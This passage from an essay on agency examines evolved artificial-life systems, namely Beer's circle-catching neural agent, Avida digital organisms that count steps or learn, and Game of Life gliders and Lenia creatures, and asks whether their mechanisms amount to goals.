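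The self-connection has to exceed 4 for this to work, because the slope of σ is never more than one quarter. *Behavior control in the sensorimotor loop with short-term synaptic dynamics* describes the same effect in a related kind of artificial neuron: strong self-excitation gives the neuron two stable states, so its response depends on its past. Living neurons can also have two stable states and switch between them after a brief input, according to *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*.

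For some positions of the object, Beer's network also has more than one resting state, mainly because pairs of interneurons inhibit each other. He points out that a system needs only an internal state to respond differently to the same scene on different occasions. No term in the equation represents a goal, and every quantity in it changes by a fixed rule.

### How the organism tells the shapes apart

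The organism first centres the object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it. The scans get smaller under a circle until the organism stops in the centre, but under a diamond it moves well away. The two paths look alike at first and separate at the second change of direction, where the organism turns back towards a circle but only pauses under a diamond before moving further off.

A circle of this size fits exactly inside the diamond, so the shapes differ only at the corners. Beer tried objects with every combination of the three corners the organism can see. A corner on either side was enough to make the organism avoid the object, while the bottom corner made hardly any difference. The organism therefore relies mainly on width, and it switches from catching to avoiding when objects are about 33 units wide.

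To explain the scanning, Beer worked out what the network would do if an object stayed still at each point in the organism's field of view. At some points the organism would eventually move towards the object's centre line, at others it would move away, and in a region along the middle it would stop. In a real trial, the object keeps moving across the organism's view, so the network's resting state changes before the network can reach it. Beer calls this lag "neuronal inertia". It makes the organism overshoot the middle until the changed input turns it back, which produces the scanning. When he made the interneurons respond faster, performance dropped sharply.

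Under a circle, the organism crosses the middle three times. On the fourth approach, it enters the region where it stops and has too little inertia to leave. A diamond is wider, so it touches the outer rays from further up. The regions where the organism moves away are therefore larger and take effect sooner, so the organism moves aside before it can settle.

This account explains an odd result from Beer's later tests on shapes between circles and diamonds, which the organism had not met during evolution. It caught some that were about 40 units wide but avoided slightly narrower and slightly wider ones. With the shapes it caught, the organism reaches the stopping region at the third crossing instead of the fourth. If this is right, even wider objects should make it stop at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both effects, one between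 about 48 and 54 units and the other from about 59 units upwards.

Beer also predicted that the organism would overshoot a circle if he cut the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9. On the last pass over a circle, interneuron 12 becomes active and inhibits interneuron 9, which has been driving the movement. When Beer cut the connection just as the circle entered the stopping region, the organism did overshoot, and it went on to avoid the circle much as it would a diamond.

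These successful predictions are much better evidence of a mechanism than the code alone. Beer himself says in a later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, that the bare mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a theory of anything. But his explanation is less complete in practice than in principle. The whole system has 16 variables, one for each neuron and two for the object's position, and nobody can picture all of its behaviour at once. He also leaves interneuron 10 out of most of the analysis because it is usually inactive. Removing it lowers the score on diamonds only from 99.38% to 99.18%, but it lowers the score on circles from 95.08% to 88.77%, which more than doubles the shortfall from a perfect score. A full explanation would have to include what that neuron does.

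### When it commits

To test whether the organism looks, decides and then acts, Beer switched the object in mid-fall. He let a circle fall for some time, replaced it with a diamond, and recorded whether the organism still caught the object. Then he repeated the trial with the switch a little later, and did the same with diamonds that became circles. If the organism decided at one moment, only switches before that moment would change the outcome.

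The outcome changed back and forth several times as the switch came later. With a circle, the organism was uncommitted while it first centred the object and largely committed to catching during the first scan. During later scans it was uncommitted again, except at each change of direction. It was largely committed for good only by the final change of direction. Beer concludes that it makes little sense to speak of a decision that comes before the behaviour expressing it.

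Switching the object changes the positions at which the organism would move towards it, move away from it or stop. The organism's response depends on where it is at the time of the switch and on the lag in its neurons, so a slightly later switch can have the opposite effect.

The standard theory of action, on which an agent's beliefs and intentions cause its movements, is hard to apply here. Beer looked for parts of the network that stand for things in the world and found none. He found no detectors of circles or corners, no pattern of interneuron activity that encodes width, and no straightforward counterpart of the decision. The same interneurons are active at several points in both circle and diamond trials. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the study, Andy Clark remarks that such behaviour seems on the surface to be a good candidate for a more traditional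 kind of explanation.

Other researchers have found representations in evolved organisms, but they used a different definition. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) modified Beer's task so that small and large blocks drift left or right as they fall, and measured representation with information theory. By this measure, representation increased as the organisms evolved. Beer objects to broad definitions because if "representation" means any internal state that correlates with something outside, the theory that minds work by representing the world has little content. So whether an organism like this satisfies the standard theory depends partly on how strictly "belief" is defined.

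### Network, body and surroundings

Beer denies that the network tells circles from diamonds, although only the network evolved. His best evidence comes from motionless objects. When the object is 75 units above it, the organism centres a circle and moves away from a diamond. At 50 units it does the opposite. This doesn't matter in an ordinary trial, because the organism has normally centred the circle or left the diamond before the object falls that far. But it means that the network contains no fixed link from "circle" to "catch". Catching circles depends on the network, the width and speed of the body's movements, the spacing of the rays and the rate at which objects fall.

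Only the network changed between this organism and its incompetent ancestors, so the network explains why this design catches circles when the early ones did not. An explanation of how it catches them also has to include the unchanged things it depends on. Similarly, a new recipe may be the only reason that today's bread is better than yesterday's, but an account of how bread rises has to mention the oven.

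In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer takes the general view that the proper unit for analysing the mechanisms of behaviour is the whole system of brain, body and environment. *Separating minimal from radical embodied cognitive neuroscience* (2024) argues similarly about crickets, which find mates by moving towards their song. It holds that the cricket's brain does not contain the process of recognising and locating the mate. It also criticises the assumption that each step in such a process must have a matching step in the brain.

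The behaviour of the coupled system still follows from 16 equations, none of which refers to a goal, and that is enough for explanatory reduction. A narrower reduction, which would match "wants the circle" or "has decided to avoid it" with some state of the network, fails. That failure doesn't show that agency is irreducible, because the network is only part of the system that produces the behaviour.

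Philosophers have also disputed whether explanations like this one are mechanistic. Zednik (2011) discusses the view that they are covering-law explanations, which derive what happens from a general law and starting conditions. Beer's analysis seems to be more than that. He says that explaining how the coupled behaviour arises, rather than just describing it, requires splitting the system into its components and studying how they interact. He then traces the result down to particular neurons, so the explanation works through parts even though the unit of explanation is large.

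An explanation of what a system does can include things outside the system. So the agent doesn't disappear into its surroundings even if the explanation of its behavior has to include the falling object. An explanation of how a bird stays up has to include air, but the air is not part of the bird.

The surroundings can include another organism. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023) put two simulated organisms on a ring. Each had to find the other and not stay with a fixed object or a "shadow" that moved with its partner, though all three produced the same signal in its one sensor. Networks of two to four neurons solved the task. The researchers found that the two organisms stayed in contact through continuing change in the coupled system, not by reaching a resting state. An account of one organism's network would therefore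 leave out the other's part in sustaining the interaction.

### Information and dynamics

In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams compared two ways of explaining an organism of this kind, which evolved to judge the relative size of two objects. An informational account describes where in the system there is information about the objects, and when. Suppose half the objects are larger and half smaller, so that learning whether an object is larger or smaller provides one bit of information. If an observer could guess correctly from a neuron's output 90% of the time, and was equally likely to be wrong about larger and smaller objects, that output would carry about 0.53 bits. A dynamical account describes which states the system moves through and what pushes it from one to the next.

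Beer and Williams analysed the same organism in both ways. They used information theory to trace information about the task through the system until it combined into a choice, and dynamical analysis to identify the geometry and timing behind that choice. In a talk, Beer calls the theories "distinct mathematical lenses" and says that we should not ask which is right. This seems correct. The 0.53 bits in the example would be a fact about the neuron, but it would not explain how the neuron affects the movement. A list of forces also does not show at a glance which of them depend on the object's size.

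The informational account can also extend beyond the network. If the organism moves left after a small object and right after a large one, its position carries information about size even if its neurons return to the same state. Researchers would have to find out how much of each organism's mechanism lies outside its nervous system, since Beer's analysis of the circle catcher can't answer that question for other organisms.

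### From one organism to others

Beer compares his organism to the frictionless planes that Galileo considered. He says such idealised cases make a principle clear but are unlikely to yield exact predictions about real animals. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that models like his can be explanatory, and that they reveal mistakes about what certain behaviours require. In this case, a behaviour that seemed to need internal representations turned out to be possible without any obvious ones. A single example is enough to establish that, but not to establish how other organisms, simulated or living, do the same thing. Beer acknowledged in 2003 that nobody had yet compared many solutions to this task.

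Later researchers have evolved more varied organisms. *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017) kept Beer's body and rays but used neurons that send separate pulses and replaced the diamonds with lines. Izquierdo evolved organisms that count. Each moved along a line of identical landmarks, found food at one, and had to return to that landmark after the food had gone. The spacing changed between trials, so the organism could not rely on distance alone. Only 32 of 1,200 evolutionary runs fully succeeded, but one of them produced a network of five neurons that could count up to five landmarks. *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs* (2026) studied evolved groups across 3,024 simulations, far too many to analyse one neuron at a time.

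*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of multiple realisation. It describes one compact evolved program that builds a different neural network for each age of a developing organism, varying the number, position and speed of the neurons. Optimising the program at only three ages was often enough to produce effective behaviour at the ages between. The behaviour stayed much the same while the wiring and its dynamics changed, so explaining the network at one age would not explain it at another.

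Some results also depend on choices in the simulation. Merritt and colleagues report that most organisms that evolved with a coarse time step failed when the computer updated them in smaller steps. Their behaviour had depended partly on how the computer approximated the equations. Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, studied a model of a child on a swing, with parameters set by hand. When they spread the controller along a strip of simulated tissue instead of treating it as a point, the model needed a stronger link between sensing and movement to get the swing going. Neither result undermines Beer's explanation of his own organism, but both are reasons to be cautious about applying its details to animals.

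### Whether it has goals

Someone who assumes that the organism wants to catch circles and avoid diamonds will correctly predict nearly every ordinary trial. On Dennett's account, that is a fair reason to call it an agent. The assumption gives wrong predictions for a circle that hangs 50 units above the organism, and for some diamonds about 51 units wide, which the organism catches. But animals also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, so its mistakes don't show that it has no goal.

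The organism does worse on the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues. It is plausibly a source of activity, since its movements change what it senses next. But Beer drew its boundary when he wrote the program. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) observes that models of this type take the body, brain and sensors as given, and so don't address what makes something a body or an agent. The organism also has no norm of its own, because catching a circle doesn't feed it and missing one doesn't damage it. A catch counts as a success only in the part of the program that computes the score.

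If Beer had reversed the scores, evolution would have favoured organisms that catch diamonds. *Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (2018) used similar rays and falling objects but also scored its organism on balancing a pole, which benefits the organism no more than catching a circle does. Kenton and colleagues' test is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and it also suggests that the goal comes from the scoring. If someone swapped the two motors in Beer's organism, its fixed connections would go on sending the same commands and it would move the wrong way. A new round of evolution could correct this, but only because the fitness function would still reward catching circles.

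The bacterium uses food to rebuild itself, whereas the simulated organism has no stake in catching circles. One can object that natural selection shaped the bacterium too, and that a history of selection makes catching circles the organism's function, much as pumping blood is the function of a heart. That may be so, but a function of this kind does not give the organism a stake in the outcome. *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* makes the related criticism that this whole approach explains how cognitive agents work without asking what makes something cognitive. Its own answer requires the system to regulate the structures on which its stability depends.

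By that standard, Beer's organism has no goal of its own; evolution selected its behaviour to fit Beer's goal. One could try to give it a stake in catching circles by making its connections decay unless it caught them. It would then need circles to keep working, but the experimenter would still have decided that it needed circles rather than diamonds.

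## Digital organisms that evolved to count their steps

Beer's program copied the designs that scored best, whereas the organisms in Avida are computer programs that copy themselves. Researchers can record every instruction an organism runs and every ancestor it had. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (2023) describes Avida as the most widely used software for research on digital evolution.

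An Avida organism consists of a genome, which is a circular list of instructions, and a simulated processor that carries them out in order. The processor has three registers (AX, BX and CX), which each hold one number, and two stacks, which hold more. It also has several "heads", which point to places in memory. The 26 standard instructions do simple things, such as add two numbers, compare them, or jump to another part of the genome.

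The organisms live on a grid that usually has room for 3,600. When an organism divides, its offspring replaces whatever was in the cell it takes, so organisms that copy themselves faster tend to leave more descendants. Copying errors make some offspring differ from their parents. Researchers can also reward certain computations or movements by giving the organisms that perform them more processor time.

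### One life cycle

The ancestor that Richard Lenski and colleagues used in their 2003 experiments has 50 instructions, of which 15 are needed for copying and 35 do nothing. TeachEngineering's *Introduction to the Avida Digital Life Platform* describes what the instructions do, so a reader can follow the ancestor through its whole life. The three "nop" instructions do nothing alone, but they modify the instruction before them or serve as labels.

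| Instructions, in order | What happens | Steps used |
|---|---|---|
| h-alloc | Sets aside memory for an offspring | 1 |
| h-search, nop-C, nop-A | Finds the label at the end of the genome | 1 |
| mov-head, nop-C | Moves the writing head there | 1 |
| nop-C, 35 times | Nothing | 35 |
| h-search | Marks the start of the copying loop | 1 |
| h-copy | Copies one instruction to the offspring | 50 |
| if-label, nop-C, nop-A | Checks whether the end label has just gone across | 50 |
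| h-divide | If it has, splits off the offspring | 1 |
| mov-head, nop-A, nop-B | If it has not, returns to the start of the loop | 49 |

The last two nops also form the end label. The steps add up to 189, exactly the number that Lenski and colleagues report for producing one offspring. No instruction refers to survival or reproduction as an aim. The organism reproduces because a loop copies one instruction after another until it reaches a label.

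### Evolving a logic function

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, studied how evolution could produce a feature that needs many parts. They rewarded organisms for performing any of nine logic functions on one or two strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida has only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing one of the two easiest functions made an organism run twice as fast, and performing EQU made it run 32 times as fast.

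Each population started with 3,600 copies of the ancestor and evolved for about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's speed.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more genomes, about 21 million on average compared with 12 million. No particular simpler function was essential, but evolution needed some of them to build on. This also shows how much the outcome depended on the rewards the researchers chose.

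For one population, Lenski and colleagues took the most common genome at the end and traced its line of descent back to the ancestor. The complete line contained 344 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 reduced it. Step 110 was among the most harmful. It destroyed a simpler function and halved the organism's fitness. The next mutation produced EQU and multiplied fitness by eight.

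The harmful mutation might have spread only because a beneficial one happened to follow it. To test this, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, at step 110, in the first organism that could perform EQU, and the organism lost that ability. So the harmful mutation was necessary for EQU in that genome. The list of ancestors contained both mutations, but it took an experiment to show that the second depended on the first.

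They also replaced each of that organism's 60 instructions, one at a time, with one that does nothing. In 35 cases the organism could no longer perform EQU, and 22 of those 35 instructions were also necessary for simpler functions. This method can miss instructions that have a backup. In another population, an organism seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the best handwritten program uses, because parts of its genome could replace each other's function.

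### The organism that turned back

Performing EQU involves no movement or searching, so it is a poor example of agency. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) provide a better one in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*. They were studying how memory evolves, and based their task on experiments in which honeybees followed visual signals through a maze.

Each organism had its own grid with a path of food on it. New instructions let it step forward, turn 45 degrees, and sense the cell it was standing on. Sensing returned 0 on a straight stretch of path, 2 at a right turn, 4 at a left turn, and −1 on an empty cell. Each new path cell doubled the organism's bonus, unless a step onto an empty cell cancelled it. Each organism got one of four paths at random, two with only right turns and two with only left turns. The researchers ran 50 populations, each starting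 from an organism that could only copy itself.

Since an organism can sense only the cell under it, the researchers thought the best possible strategy was to follow the path, take one step off the end and stop. Other populations evolved this strategy, and one population's final organism also used it on left-turn paths. But on right-turn paths, it followed the path to its end, turned round and went back the way it had come, without ever touching an empty cell.

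Grabowski and colleagues then tested the organism on new paths. When they lengthened the end of a familiar right-turn path, it turned back before reaching the new end because it was counting its steps. It also coped with a lengthened left-turn path, but on an unfamiliar left-turn path it turned the wrong way at the first corner and got stuck. It followed an unfamiliar right-turn path to the end but failed to reproduce.

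### How the counter works

The genome has 185 instructions, and the organism counts using a loop of 16 of them. It begins each pass by turning right. It then senses its cell and skips ahead by the number it senses.

| Cell | Instructions skipped | Rest of the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | Turns back to the left, steps forward, adds 1 to the count |
| Right turn | 2 | Keeps the turn, steps forward, adds 1 to the count |
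| Left turn | 4 | Keeps the turn, stays where it is, adds 1 to the count |

The researchers had chosen 2 and 4 as signals for turns, and evolution used them as distances to jump within the program.

On right-turn paths, an instruction called get-head sets the limit for the count by writing its own position in the genome, 128, into register CX. After 127 steps, the count in BX reaches 128, the two registers match, and the loop ends. The organism can then run the instructions that complete its reproduction. Both right-turn paths had 127 steps after the third turn. On left-turn paths, the same loop counts turns instead of steps. It ends when the count reaches the sensed number 4, and later instructions make four more turns, which leaves the organism facing along the path.

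Grabowski and colleagues attribute the failures on unfamiliar paths to the early part of the path, where the turns did not follow the usual pattern. Their published program suggests a more exact reason for the right-turn failure. On a straight cell, the sensed 0 overwrites the 128 in CX, so the registers can match at 128 only on a pass that began on a right-turn cell. If the count reaches 128 on a straight stretch, the organism misses its only chance to leave the loop and never reproduces. If this is right, moving a single turn by one cell could trap it.

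The researchers also disabled each instruction in the loop separately. Six were necessary only on right-turn paths, two only on left-turn paths, six on both and two on neither. The instruction that adds 1 to the count was one of the two necessary only on left-turn paths. This was puzzling because the organism visibly counts its steps on right-turn paths.

They solved the puzzle by running the organism without that instruction. On a left-turn path, the count never reached 4, so the organism stayed in the loop forever and left no offspring. On a right-turn path, both registers held 0 early on, and because they matched, the loop ended too soon. The organism wandered off the path but still reproduced, with a much smaller bonus. So counting did matter on right-turn paths, although the organism could reproduce without it.

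### How the counter evolved

Grabowski and colleagues traced the organism's ancestry back about 11,000 generations. A mutation in the first seven generations let an ancestor move, which nearly doubled its fitness. The instructions for sensing and jumping were together by about generation 360, but brought no immediate benefit. More than a thousand generations later, three mutations in one offspring put the instructions for stepping, adding and comparing next to each other, which reduced its fitness to about 97% of its parent's. A later mutation added the instruction that repeats the loop, and the organism then ran almost four times as fast.

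The loop reached its final form after about 8,700 generations. The organism that had it could follow left-turn paths perfectly but still failed on right-turn paths. Around generation 9,600, an offspring gained one extra instruction somewhere before the loop. This moved every later instruction along by one place, putting get-head at position 128, and the organism could now follow both kinds of path.

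The importance of this mutation would be hard to guess from a list of genomes, because it changed no instruction in the counter. It mattered only because the counter used a position in the genome as a number. Someone who understands the loop can see why one more instruction anywhere before it would change how far the organism walks.

Counting evolved in only one of the 50 populations, and the researchers did not directly reward it. They call its appearance "a complete surprise". But they chose to reward staying on the path, so only the means to that end evolved without their direction.

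### Organisms that learn

The counter is closely fitted to a few paths. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) set a task in which no inherited rule could give the right answer at every turn. One random number between 1 and 100 signalled left turns on the trail, and another signalled right turns. The numbers stayed the same throughout an organism's life but were different for its offspring. To follow the trail without repeated mistakes, each organism had to learn which number meant which direction.

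The researchers scored each organism by subtracting the number of empty cells it stepped on from the number of food cells it visited, then dividing by the total number of food cells on the trail. Three of the evolved strategies could take an organism to the end of the trail.

| Strategy | What the organism does at turns | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | Always tries the same direction first, and goes back if it was wrong | 78–84% |
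| Imprinting | Learns the signal once and cannot change it | 97–99% |
| Relearning | Learns the signal, and learns again if the signals change | 95–99% |

In a first experiment, 150 populations evolved on trails that began in a predictable way. In 54 of them, the final organism could finish the trail. Of these 54 organisms, 42 used error recovery, 11 used imprinting, and one combined error recovery with inherited moves that matched the start of the trails. Another 50 populations evolved on trails whose first turns were unpredictable, and none produced an organism that got past the first turn. Evolution seems to have needed some reliable pattern to produce the simple reactions from which learning could develop.

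In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the two signals near the end of each trail. Only 18 of 900 populations evolved any ability to cope with the swap. In 10 of these, the organisms could relearn as often as the signals changed, although their ancestors had never experienced more than one swap in a lifetime. A typical relearner turns in its default direction at a new signal. If it lands on an empty cell, it steps back, turns the other way and stores the signal. From then on, it turns correctly whenever it meets that signal.

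In one line of descent, a single mutation turned error recovery into relearning and raised the score from 81% to 98%. The parent already recovered from wrong turns and had instructions for storing a signal, but it did not use what it stored. The mutation changed the program's execution order so that the organism stored the current signal after each mistake.

### A trace and an explanation

A trace is a log of a run that lists each instruction the processor carried out, what the registers held, what the organism sensed and where it moved. Avida can record a complete trace and a complete list of ancestors, and nobody has either for a living organism. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, describe the closest natural case, a laboratory population of *E. coli* that evolved to digest citrate. Researchers could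 restart its evolution, but only from the generations they had frozen.

A complete trace leaves a lot unexplained. Grabowski and colleagues had traces of the counter on both kinds of path but were puzzled about the role of its central instruction until they removed it. A trace covers one run on one path, so it can't establish that the organism turns back at a distance set by the position of get-head, which is a fact about many possible runs. To establish that, someone has to change the path or the program and see whether the organism behaves as predicted.

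A complete program still needs explaining, even though anyone who wonders what a change would do can make the change and run it. That is a great advantage over working with cells, but a thousand runs would give a thousand separate answers, and we would still have to find out what they have in common. The copying loop is a small example. The *Supplementary Information* to the 2003 paper records that fitness rose by 36% at the third step of the line of descent, which added a second h-copy to the loop. Each pass then copied two instructions in four steps instead of one in three, so making an offspring took about 140 steps instead of about 190. We can therefore calculate the recorded gain from how the loop works, since 190 divided by 140 is about 1.36.

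A record of ancestors has the same limits. Ferguson and Ofria evolved 200 populations on a simpler version of the learning task, and learning evolved in 16. For four of these, they restarted evolution about 50 times from each of many ancestors along the line of descent and counted how often learning evolved again. In each line, a single step raised the chance of learning by 36 to 64 percentage points. When these steps first occurred, one was helpful, one was harmful, and two had no noticeable effect on fitness.

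In one line, for example, a mutation made an instruction redundant and changed nothing else. Another mutation could then replace that instruction with a right turn, and learning followed 53 steps after the first change. The first change would look unimportant in a list of mutations and their effects, yet 92% of the restarts that began with it led to learning. In another line, two successive mutations seemed to make learning more likely, but the researchers could not tell how they had changed the way the program worked, even with the whole genome from before and after.

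*Digital Evolution*, a 2003 article, describes an experiment in which Lenski tested every mutation before it entered the population, then allowed or blocked it according to its effect. Experiments like this use an organism's history to explain why it has a particular mechanism, but they don't help explain how the mechanism works. If someone typed in the step-counting organism's genome by hand, the copy would have no ancestors but would still turn back after the same number of steps.

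The explanation of the counter is therefore a good mechanistic explanation. It identifies the parts, accounts for successes and failures, and refers to no goals. It is incomplete, because Grabowski and colleagues analyse the loop's 16 instructions much more closely than the rest of the program, including the part that brings the organism back along the path. But nothing suggests that the remaining instructions work differently.

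### Whether memory and learning make an agent

Memory alone cannot be enough for agency, since a car's mileage counter also measures distance but pursues no goal. Unlike the mileage counter, the evolved organism uses its count to determine where it goes. But "it wants to stay on the path" predicts its behaviour well only on paths like those of its ancestors. When the right-turn path was lengthened, the organism turned away from food that was still in front of it.

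The relearner is a much better candidate for agency. It does well on Dennett's account because someone who assumes that it is trying to stay on the trail can predict what it will do, even on trails and with signals that neither it nor its ancestors ever encountered. It also comes closer than Beer's organism to having the representations that the standard theory requires, because it stores a number that represents a turn in one direction, causes its movements, and changes when that number proves wrong. The stored number can reasonably be called a very simple belief.

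It's harder to find anything like a desire. Pontes and colleagues suggest that a system of values evolved along with the behaviour. In their view, an organism that backs away from an empty cell in effect judges the experience to be bad, and learning attaches this judgement to the signal that led there. They also point out that the values are built into the way the program reacts, rather than being a separate part of it. One could say a thermostat dislikes the cold in the same sense, so the word "value" adds little here unless the organism can do something with its values that a fixed reaction could not.

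Kenton and colleagues' test is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and it helps to show what learning adds. When the researchers swap the signals, turning right at a certain number no longer leads to food, and the relearner changes what it does within its own lifetime. Beer's organism has fixed connections, so it could not have adjusted to swapped motors in this way. But if the researchers began to reward empty cells and penalise food, the relearner would go on avoiding empty cells. It could not learn that staying on the trail now lowered its score, because it has no access to that score and its program treats an empty cell as an error whatever the consequences.

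The mutation that produced relearning changed the order of a few instructions in an organism that already followed the trail and returned to it after mistakes. If learning is what makes an agent, this small change gave a non-agent offspring that were agents. That is possible, since the other parts were already there, but it seems more natural to say that learning made the organism better at something it was already doing. On that view, whether it was an agent depends on what made staying on the trail its goal.

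The case for calling these organisms agents is weakest under the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency. The organism is a source of activity, but it does not need food to hold itself together, because its instructions do not decay. It can reproduce even if it finds no food. In the experiments of Pontes and colleagues, a good score did not benefit the organism that earned it, because the extra processor time went to its offspring. The researchers also decided what counted as food.

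Evolution in Avida is less artificial than in the earlier simulations. Pontes and colleagues maintain that Avida is a case of evolution, not a simulation of it, and *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) makes the same claim. This seems right, because although the trail is only a set of numbers, the programs really do copy themselves, with errors, in a limited memory. Real evolution doesn't settle whether the programs are agents, since philosophers who deny that any program can be an agent could still accept that programs evolve. But it does suggest that if these organisms have any goal that isn't just a reward set by researchers, that goal is more likely to involve copying themselves than following a trail.

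## Moving creatures in cellular automata

Programmers defined the boundaries of the virtual bacteria, the circle catcher and the Avida programs. A cellular automaton starts with no organisms. It consists of a grid of cells and a rule that updates each cell according to the cells around it, so any organism has to form from the cells.

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, or generation, an on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. All the cells update at once.

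Suppose five cells in a 3 × 3 square are on: the middle of the top row, the right end of the middle row, and the whole bottom row.

| Cell | Now | Neighbours that are on | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, middle | On | 1 | Off |
| Middle row, right | On | 3 | On |
| Bottom row, left | On | 1 | Off |
| Bottom row, middle | On | 3 | On |
| Bottom row, right | On | 2 | On |
| Middle row, left | Off | 3 | On |
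| Just below the bottom row, middle | Off | 3 | On |

Two cells have turned off and two have turned on, and the same happens in each of the next three generations. After four generations, the original shape is back, one cell further down and one cell further right. This pattern, called the glider, moves diagonally across an empty grid forever, though no cell moves. After twelve generations, none of its on cells are in the square where it started.

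### What makes a glider an individual

Because no cell travels, one could doubt that the glider is a thing that travels. Beer has examined what would make it one, starting from the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In this theory, a living system is a network of processes that keeps producing the parts on which the network depends. Beer first applied the theory to the glider in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004).

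*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) argues that a glider includes the off cells next to its five on cells, because the pattern would break up if those neighbors were on. The glider therefore has 22 cells, and the seventeen off cells form its boundary. It has two shapes, each of which can appear in four orientations and two mirror images, giving 16 arrangements. The glider survives a generation if one of these arrangements follows another, even if it occupies different cells.

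The 24 cells around the glider can be on or off in 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million, and Beer tried them all. When the glider was in one of its two shapes, 99.57% of these surroundings destroyed it, and in the other shape 99.87% did, leaving roughly 72,000 and 22,000 that it survives. These fall into six classes. Two have no effect on the glider, and the other four shift it to a different point in its cycle or change its direction. The glider's present arrangement and the class of its surroundings are enough to predict its next arrangement, so this coarse description works without tracking single cells.

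In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) obtained the same result from the glider's internal organisation. They listed 352 processes, such as a cell turning on because three particular neighbours are on, and 5,912 links by which the result of one process makes another possible. All but 32 of the processes form a closed network, and those 32 produce cells that the glider leaves behind. The network determines which surroundings the glider can survive. The conditions under which a glider ends therefore follow from the rule of the whole world, whereas in many models of simple cells, the cell "dies" when some chemical falls below a level that the modeller chose.

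However, individuality, which Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent, still depends here on one narrow choice by an observer. Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone once anything disrupts its organisation. They acknowledge that its limits would be different if they counted a glider that re-formed immediately as having survived.

Individuals of this kind are also common. Each of the 16 arrangements needs five particular cells on and seventeen off, so if each cell starts on with probability p, the expected number of gliders per cell is

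16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷

Gliders are most common in a random grid when each cell has a probability of p = 5/22 of starting alive. A grid of 100 × 100 cells then contains about 1.2 gliders on average. Beer found in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020) that their surroundings destroy almost all of these immediately. New gliders form from the remains of other patterns. For a wide range of starting densities, the number of gliders peaks at about generation 60 and then falls to almost none over several thousand generations. Gliders have no genome, but a few kinds of surroundings split one glider into two, whose properties depend on those of the original.

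*Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) works out every possible life of a glider on small enough grids, taking into account how the glider and its surroundings change each other. No explanation of *E. coli* or the circle catcher is as complete. But the glider is a poor candidate for an agent, because nearly everything it could encounter destroys it.

### A continuous Game of Life

Lenia, which Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced in 2019, replaces on and off with any value between 0 and 1. One can think of the value as the amount of matter in the cell. Leaving out some detail, the rule is

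a(t + 1) = clip[ a(t) + (1/T) · Σ_k G_k(K_k ∗ a(t)) ]

where a is the value of a cell. K_k is a kernel, a set of weights for the cells nearby, and K_k ∗ a is the sum of those cells' values multiplied by their weights. The growth function G_k turns this sum into an increase or a decrease. Σ_k adds up the changes if there are several kernels, T sets how small each step is, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1.

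Suppose there is one kernel, T is 10, and the growth function gives +1 if the weighted sum is between 0.1 and 0.2 and −1 otherwise. A cell with a value of 0.4 then rises to 0.5 if its weighted sum is 0.15, and falls to 0.3 if the sum is 0.25. (Real growth functions are smooth.) A cell's value therefore rises only when there is some matter nearby but not too much. A pattern moves if matter builds up at its front as fast as it disappears at its back. This balance is easily upset, and under most rules any pattern either vanishes or spreads over the whole grid.

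### A search for creatures that survive collisions

People had found moving patterns in Lenia by hand, but these often fell apart when they hit something. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* describes how Gautier Hamon and colleagues found patterns that could survive collisions. They added a second layer of obstacles to the grid, and a fixed rule that removed any matter that touched one. The patterns had no sensors, so an obstacle could affect a pattern only by deforming it.

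The search adjusted the 132 numbers that define the rule and a starting pattern of 40 × 40 cells. The left half of the grid was empty and the right half contained eight round obstacles, which the program put in new random places for every simulation. The search then repeated these steps:

1. It picked a target position, usually a little further away than any earlier pattern had reached.
2. It took the earlier design that had come closest to the target, and sometimes changed some of its numbers at random.
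3. It ran the design for 50 time steps and measured how much the final state differed from a disc of matter at the target.
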